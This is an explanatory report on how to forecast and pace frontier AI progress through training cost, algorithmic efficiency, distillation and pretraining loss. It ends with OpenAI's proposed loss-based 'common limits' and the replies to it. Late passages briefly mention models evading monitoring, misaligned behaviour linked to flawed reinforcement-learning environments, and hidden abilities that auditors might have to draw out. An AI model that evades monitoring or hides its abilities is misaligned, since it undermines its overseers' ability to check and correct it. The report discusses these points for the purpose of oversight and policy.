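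Byrnes offers the split as a plausible fit, not a measurement. He says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert on the subject. The hardware factor assumes that compute per dollar grew 30% a year. At the 41% that Pilz and colleagues cite, hardware would account for 11x, leaving 54x instead of 100x for the other three factors combined. Byrnes also argues that optimisation has a ceiling, since a chip can't run faster than its peak speed. Part of the past fall may therefore not continue.

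Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether training costs fall 2.5x or 4.5x a year. A model that costs $400 million to train today would cost $10 million to match after four years at GPT-2's rate of 2.5x, or after about two and a half years at the 4.5x rate from GPT-4 to V3. GPT-2's rate comes from a small, old model, and the faster rate depends on a rough estimate of GPT-4's cost, so neither reliably predicts how fast the cost of the next dangerous capability will fall.

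### Training cost as a warning sign

Spending on the largest models gives useful early warning. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model the following February. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona helped Epoch AI estimate the size of the cluster, so outsiders may spot a large training run before the model is released. Budgets give even earlier notice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest laboratories planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few organisations can spend that much, so it is fairly easy to list which ones might reach a new ability first.

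Training cost is weaker on accuracy. Amodei's dates for billion-dollar models have passed without a public estimate clearly confirming them, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run. The falling price has also been a poor guide to how long followers take to catch up. If the leading run costs $400 million and a follower has $27 million, about what Z.ai spent on final runs in a year, the follower should need almost two years to match the leader with costs falling 4.5x a year. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, was only six to seven months behind the closed models. A forecast based on cost alone would have been much too late, though Z.ai's budget may well have grown since, and it may have learned from stronger models.

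Developers know their budgets before training starts, but the public usually depends on companies' selective disclosures of cost. Anthropic contacted Willison about Sonnet 3.7 after he published a piece on it, and DeepSeek's low figures were good publicity. Stock market filings are more dependable because companies must report their spending in them, but they rarely give the cost of a single model.

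A developer can also easily understate training cost without lying. It can quote only the final run, count depreciation on its chips instead of the price of renting them, or distill from another model and leave out that model's cost. A law with a dollar limit would have to specify which costs count. A limit on a company's total research spending would avoid arguments about which costs belong to which model.

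## Algorithmic efficiency: how much compute a given ability needs

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold, and cheaper chips explain only part of the drop. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms and better data together cut the computation needed about 40-fold. Algorithmic efficiency measures this kind of saving. To estimate it, researchers fix a level of performance, find the least training compute that reached it at each date, and fit a line to the decline.

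Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known models to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7x a year.

### Where the usual 3x comes from

Language models are harder to compare over time, because few old and new models have taken the same test. Epoch AI's 2024 study, the source of the usual figure of 3x a year, therefore fitted one formula to 231 models. It used their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. In simplified form:

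> Loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

More parameters or more training text lower the loss, and α and β set how quickly. "Effective" means the formula multiplies each quantity by a factor that grows every year. If a 2020 model matches a 2018 model of the same size with half as much text, data efficiency has doubled in two years. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters times the data, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of the gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

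Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3x to 1.8x a year).

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000x, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. But the data contain no case of even a 10,000x gain, because no one in 2014 trained a model using 2014 methods and 2023 levels of compute. The study also doesn't show whether a model needed less text because its algorithms learned faster or because the text was better, and it excludes post-training, the later stages of training.

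The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data gains that came from the methods, and the estimate of progress is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high.

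Some evidence points to the second case. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β, which measures how much extra data improves performance, at about 0.37, but Epoch AI's fit gave about 0.04. A lower β makes the fit attribute more of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the growth rate by nine, which would turn 3x a year into about 13% a year. Epoch AI attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its data, and Whitfill accepts that the two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection.

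Epoch AI has not replaced the 3x rate with a new official one. Its November 2026 dashboard tracks compute, cost and chips but gives no figure for algorithmic efficiency. The closest to a current figure is Ho's guess of 10x a year.

### Inventions that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000x gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a 2x difference. Going from an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brought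 the total to about 76x, which is 290 times too small to explain the full gain.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29x as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, gives a gap of 352x between the LSTM and an early Transformer.

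A second change that mattered more at large scale was a better rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured bigger models too strongly, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this. The correction makes little difference to small models but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Together the two changes account for about 1,300x of the 3,360x gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, or 88% on a log scale.

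The yearly rate of efficiency improvement depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose nobody had improved the Transformer after 2017 but training compute had kept growing. Each larger Transformer would have beaten an LSTM trained with the same compute by a wider margin, and the standard method would have counted the widening as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show this effect with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

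Better algorithms have helped the largest developers most. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, algorithmic progress may have cut the compute needed by only about 20x over a decade, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in hardware. The largest developers cut theirs by thousands of times, so a group with a small budget can't assume that the published rate applies to it.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP and no data supports the curves over the last five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho finds the argument persuasive but warns against relying on one paper, and thinks scale dependence might change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% either way, the two inventions still explained most of the gain.

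*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because developers looked for algorithms that suited their growing runs. If so, a shortage of compute or a legal cap on it could push researchers towards methods that work well in small runs, and the past pattern might not continue.

### Better algorithms or better data

Byrnes relies heavily on these experiments. He argues that core learning algorithms have become less than 10x more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2x for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He gives no estimate for the methods that let models handle long documents.

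Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a much higher rate in 2025, about 4x a year. He said companies constantly find "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of 2x and a few of 10x. Byrnes points out that several years at that rate would imply gains in the thousands, and he suspects double-counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at only 40%, and its engineers work until it is back at 60%. If the company counts that repair as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. However, Amodei sees private experiments that Byrnes can't, and some of Amodei's multipliers may come from data.

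Data may be the largest source of efficiency gains. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, such as new optimisers and bigger changes to model design. Ho finds the data explanation attractive because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not very different in design, despite being almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, which is hard to attribute to its architecture.

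Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth 12.0x in compute and better model recipes 3.7x. The gains were mostly independent, and together they make 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year, with data supplying about two-thirds on a log scale.

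The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens, mostly the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. The later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Small models may benefit more from this filtering than large ones, since they have less capacity to spare for poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it repeatedly on the same pages, which works less well. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate the value of the model recipes, which mainly helped by letting developers train much larger models without the run failing. Since their largest run used ten million times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP, the 12.0x is best read as a result about small developers.

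### Loss, benchmarks and whose progress

The measured gains from better training data depend on the test. Loss on Wikipedia text measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia, so a developer who trains on textbooks and worked solutions may see little improvement on it. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning do capture the improvement, but they also capture gains from post-training. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and maths benchmarks as 10x more training compute would have given them. Part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to use, because reasoning models use far more compute each time they answer.

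Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single score built from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume:

> Score = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Models of different sizes within one family share the same recipe, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts this to an equivalent growth in compute of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year. The top score was rising about 0.55 a year, so better algorithms and data supplied a little over half of the increase.

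The 6x estimate is based on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20x, for reasons that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1x to 50x. When they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, their estimate rose to 9x.

The 6x figure is for the frontier and excludes distilled models as far as possible. Aaron Scher's December 2025 post for MIRI is the source of the 16x to 60x range. He measured catch-up and included distilled models. For each score on another benchmark average, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute, then combined the slopes. The median slope was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x. He forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x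 to 200x.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a fall in training compute of about 40x a year. But the newer model cost more to run on the same tests because it wrote out long chains of reasoning.

A single pair of models can distort fits like these. GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute and similar scores. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, but it mostly reflects how much compute xAI had used for the result it got. A trend line that starts from an inefficient leading model will fall steeply even if methods don't improve. When Scher dropped Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which critics had named as such cases, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at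 16x, so inefficient leading models explain only some of the measured rate of improvement.

The table compares the main estimates. The yearly rates for Patel and Han and for Gundlach and colleagues' small runs come from annualizing their totals over the period.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Whose progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Judgement from published experiments | Core algorithms only, since 2018 | 1.3x |
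| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Loss | Runs of about 10^16 FLOP | about 1.35x |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks | Runs of 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | Loss, extrapolated | Notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Loss | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | Best models, distilled ones excluded | 6x |
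| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 guess | Judgement | All stages of training | 10x |
| MIRI | Ten benchmarks | Cheapest models to match a score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

Estimates of the rate are higher when they use benchmarks instead of loss, and when they measure progress in copying existing abilities instead of inventing algorithms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The estimates at the bottom of the table are the most relevant to when many people could train a dangerous model, though even these may overstate what followers' models can do, because developers can tune models to benchmarks.

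### Distillation

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, is one reason catch-up is so fast. The answers are cleaner and better targeted than web text, so the student needs far less compute to reach a given ability.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, initially solved under 1% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Training it on questions and final answers alone raised that to 3%, while training it on the written-out reasoning of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to between 52% and 55%. The gain on harder competition problems was slight, from 11% with final answers to at most 16% with the reasoning.

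When a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, a larger one keeps more of the stronger model's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, using AIME (a hard school maths contest), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
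|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA. Ho, who wrote the newsletter, would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it in every area. He guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. The larger saving would apply to someone who wants only one dangerous skill.

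Distillation also needs relatively little data. Developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens of its output, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that for students of up to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning usually gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. Distillation is not always the best use of a fixed amount of compute, though, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) works out when ordinary training is better.

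Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a student model needs a teacher model that is already better. If the best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can recreate most of its abilities with less compute, but it can't show what a model with ten times the effective compute would do. Leaders also use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, such as OpenAI's "mini" series, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. The effective-compute formula for the frontier should therefore leave out most of these savings, while the formula for the cost of matching an existing model should include them.

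Followers learn from the leaders' papers and products, know that a result is possible, and can hire the leaders' staff. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute. These advantages are limited because leaders also learn from followers, especially from open-weight models, and can refuse to sell access to their strongest systems. Ho doubts that a developer with a tenth of the compute can fully keep up.

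The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is easier to observe than the saving in compute. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the delay closer to seven or eight months.

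### What outsiders can't see

Every estimate in the table depends on models whose training compute outsiders could estimate. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, their methods, or how much compute they use in post-training. Ho could not find enough public data on post-training to fit any trend. The one rate he found from a leading developer, 3x a year in Anthropic's safety policy, is an informal estimate given without reasoning.

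Leaders' secret methods don't reach smaller developers, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that other improvements may work only with a leader's own models and hardware. The public rate of progress would then be too low for the leader and possibly too high for everyone else. If a secret method that cut compute needs tenfold leaked, every follower's requirement would fall by that much at once, with no warning in the earlier trend.

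A regulator could ask developers how fast their algorithmic efficiency is improving. A company can measure its own rate, at least on the tests it uses, by comparing its new training recipe with last year's at the same compute. Small trials can mislead, because an invention that works well at large scale may show only a modest gain in a small experiment. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has also described ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Developers rarely publish data on their training progress, but in November 2026 OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which fell much faster in 2026 than before.

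### How much warning it gives

Algorithmic efficiency is little help in predicting when a new ability will first appear, because developers can measure a model's efficiency only after training it, and outsiders learn the result even later.

It is more useful for the second date, when many people can afford the ability, because the countdown starts only once a model has it. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP. The wait until 10^24 FLOP is enough depends on the rate:

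| Catch-up rate | Time for a 100-fold fall in compute |
|---|---|
| 2x a year | 6.6 years |
| 3x a year | 4.2 years |
| 20x a year | 1.5 years |
| 60x a year | 1.1 years |
| 200x a year | 10 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Scher's 80% interval. A government that planned for four years and had only one would have made the wrong preparations, so it would be safer to plan on something near 20x. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range as 3x to 60x and warns that developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models below any legal compute limit.

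The 3x trend has been a poor out-of-sample forecast of catch-up. Extending it from 2023 would have predicted a ninefold fall over two years in the compute needed to match a model, but at MIRI's lower rate the fall was about 250-fold. The comparison is a little unfair because the 3x covers only pretraining, though forecasters have often used it more broadly. Recent estimates still vary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including 2.7x from Epoch AI's study and 2.5x from image recognition. It treats the similar rate for running models, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 3x a year in *The Price of Progress*, as some support for its estimate. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a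 coincidence, since he attributes the savings in running models mainly to distillation.

Developers can also easily skew the measured rate of improvement, because they choose the benchmark and the older model to compare against. A company could report a high rate to look innovative or a low one to avoid regulation. Independent testers could limit this by fixing the reference model and the test in advance and keeping the questions private, but they would still need the developer to report honestly how much compute went into every model involved, including teacher models.

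## Pretraining loss as a combined measure of compute and algorithms

Unlike algorithmic efficiency, pretraining loss can be measured without knowing how much compute went into a model. More chips, a better design and cleaner data all lower it. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist proposed that AI companies use loss to decide when to hold back.

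### Predicting the next token

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it 100%, the loss is zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

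Suppose the test text is only three tokens long, and two models give the correct tokens these probabilities:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 50% | 10% | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Newer model | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0.74 | 2.1 |

With natural logarithms, the older model's losses on the three tokens are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the newer model's are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Every probability rose by ten percentage points, but the third token accounts for 70% of the drop in loss. The same gain in probability lowers loss more on tokens the model predicted poorly.

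Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2.9 means that the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give likely tokens short codes. The older model could compress the text to about 1.55 bits per token and the newer one to 1.07. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's figures, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

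Pretraining loss reflects both compute and algorithms, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer who uses ten times the compute with old methods may reach the same loss as one who uses the old amount of compute with methods ten times as efficient. This hardly matters for estimating when an ability will first exist, since effective compute at the frontier is also the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. It matters a lot for estimating when many people can afford the ability, because better methods can spread to small developers who lack a large budget.

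Some evidence suggests that loss tracks ability. Du et al. (2024) found that loss predicted models' performance on 12 datasets, regardless of the models' size or how much data they were trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, which was the same for all of those tasks. If dangerous abilities followed this pattern, a known level of loss could indicate when they would appear. But researchers have mostly tested the relationship between loss and performance on multiple-choice questions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that comparatively little research covers open-ended work such as writing books or doing science. Writing an attack on a computer network is also open-ended.

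### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. The table gives some of the values, most of them from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The GPT-4.5 value comes from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site oaoage. The last column is the probability a model typically gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

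| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about 4x to 10x depending on the fitting method, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).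 Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months. If it falls by 0.022 a year, that would take roughly three years.

In the formula from the section on algorithmic efficiency, loss is the sum of one term for parameters and one for data. If effective parameters and effective data each grow by a constant factor every year, each term shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly drop in loss gets smaller. A steepening curve therefore means that something else changed, either at OpenAI or in the measurement.

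### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

One possible explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research. The best outside evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic, which METR examined with unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, METR found that the pace of AI research and development there had doubled, with a range from 30% faster to three times as fast, and that automated research was probably the major cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

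Even if research at OpenAI had also doubled in speed, that would hardly make loss fall seven times as fast. Pachocki also thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think this has happened yet.

The doubling at Anthropic may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growth rate of ECI scores doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. OpenAI's doubling came in 2024 with reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's growth sped up because it made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, but later.

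Another explanation is that OpenAI applied a backlog of research ideas and unused compute together. According to gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for another very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's post for leaving it out.

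The average fall in loss over a longer period gives only rough support for a backlog. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.76 for the model behind the mathematics results. If that model dates from the autumn of 2026, the average fall was about 0.043 a year, which is twice METR's slow rate but little more than a quarter of its fast one. If OpenAI was only catching up, the average is the better guide to the future, and a model at 0.76 is between one and two years from Pachocki's window.

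The drop could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this worry. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Changing the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also affect the loss. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict, so a switch to them would raise the loss of an equally good model. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, but that change came in 2024 and can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026. The test text is a better candidate, because OpenAI's newer models may have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, and would then do better on this sample without predicting other text any better.

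More data could separate the explanations:

- **Training compute for each model.** A backlog of unused chips would show up as a jump in compute. If loss fell mostly at constant compute, better methods or data were responsible.
- **Dates of the main ideas.** If most of the methods in the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025, the research came before the most capable AI agents.
- **Loss on other texts.** A similar break on newly written books, news and scientific papers would make an artefact unlikely.
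- **The next few models.** A backlog runs out, so the rate should slow again. If AI systems are doing more of the research, the fall should continue or get steeper.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve in a reply to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies test on different text, so only the slopes are comparable. The difference supports the backlog explanation, since a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on, but AI may still have helped somewhat at both companies.

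### Better models with the same loss

Whatever caused the drop in 2026, loss had already failed as a measure of overall ability. Anthropic compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, its own index of general ability, which is separate from Epoch AI's ECI. oaoage lists the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
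| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On a line fitted through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, a fall of 0.028 in loss is worth 10 points. That line puts o3 at about 128, which misses nearly all of its gain over GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

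The gains came from post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss. Reasoning before answering doesn't lower the loss either. A model may solve a maths problem far more often if it works through it step by step, but loss only measures how well the model predicts the next token in an existing text.

Loss also changed little over a much longer period of progress, with only a small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived. The pace did not change on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a coding test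 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that time. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest a possible explanation, which is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks with little change in its loss. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

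### A common limit on loss

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow development together, but it was unclear how anyone would measure the pace, as the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. In response, Pachocki proposed "common limits", under which developers would promise not to exceed a certain level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gives is a successor to tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

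Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms. A company that finds a more efficient method can train a stronger model without using more FLOP, so it stays under a compute limit, but the stronger model would still have a lower loss.

Pachocki acknowledged that losses are hard to compare across companies, have no direct link to tests of specific behaviour, and miss progress outside pretraining, and that no one knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The unknown floor makes it hard to choose a limit. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.69 would cover about a quarter of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.50, but almost two-thirds if it were 0.65.

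Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit on pretraining loss has three problems. First, loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Under a limit of 0.88, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 but could have trained the higher-scoring o3. Second, a developer could change its training recipe to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Third, the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning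 environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would measure a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants companies to track AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as closely as performance.

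Anthropic also has a practical reason to worry about how companies would calculate the limit. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's tokeniser cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 30 on a piece of code. If one company's tokeniser cuts the code into 30 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other's cuts it into 40, its loss per token is 0.75. A limit of 0.8 per token would stop only the second company. The companies could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. OpenAI researchers quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenisers was not hard.

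The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, analysed a simple version of the idea in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least a few months (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). In the paper's extreme example of gaming, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with a company that switched to predicting several tokens at once, since it could have good reasons for doing so. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model some extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

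They worry more that algorithmic progress would accumulate unused, because a limit on loss would not stop companies from looking for better methods. If methods improve 3x a year and the limit lasts two years, a company that then breaks it could raise its effective compute ninefold without buying more chips. Someone who had never agreed to the limit could get the same increase through theft or a leak. The limit also does not restrict post-training, and they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

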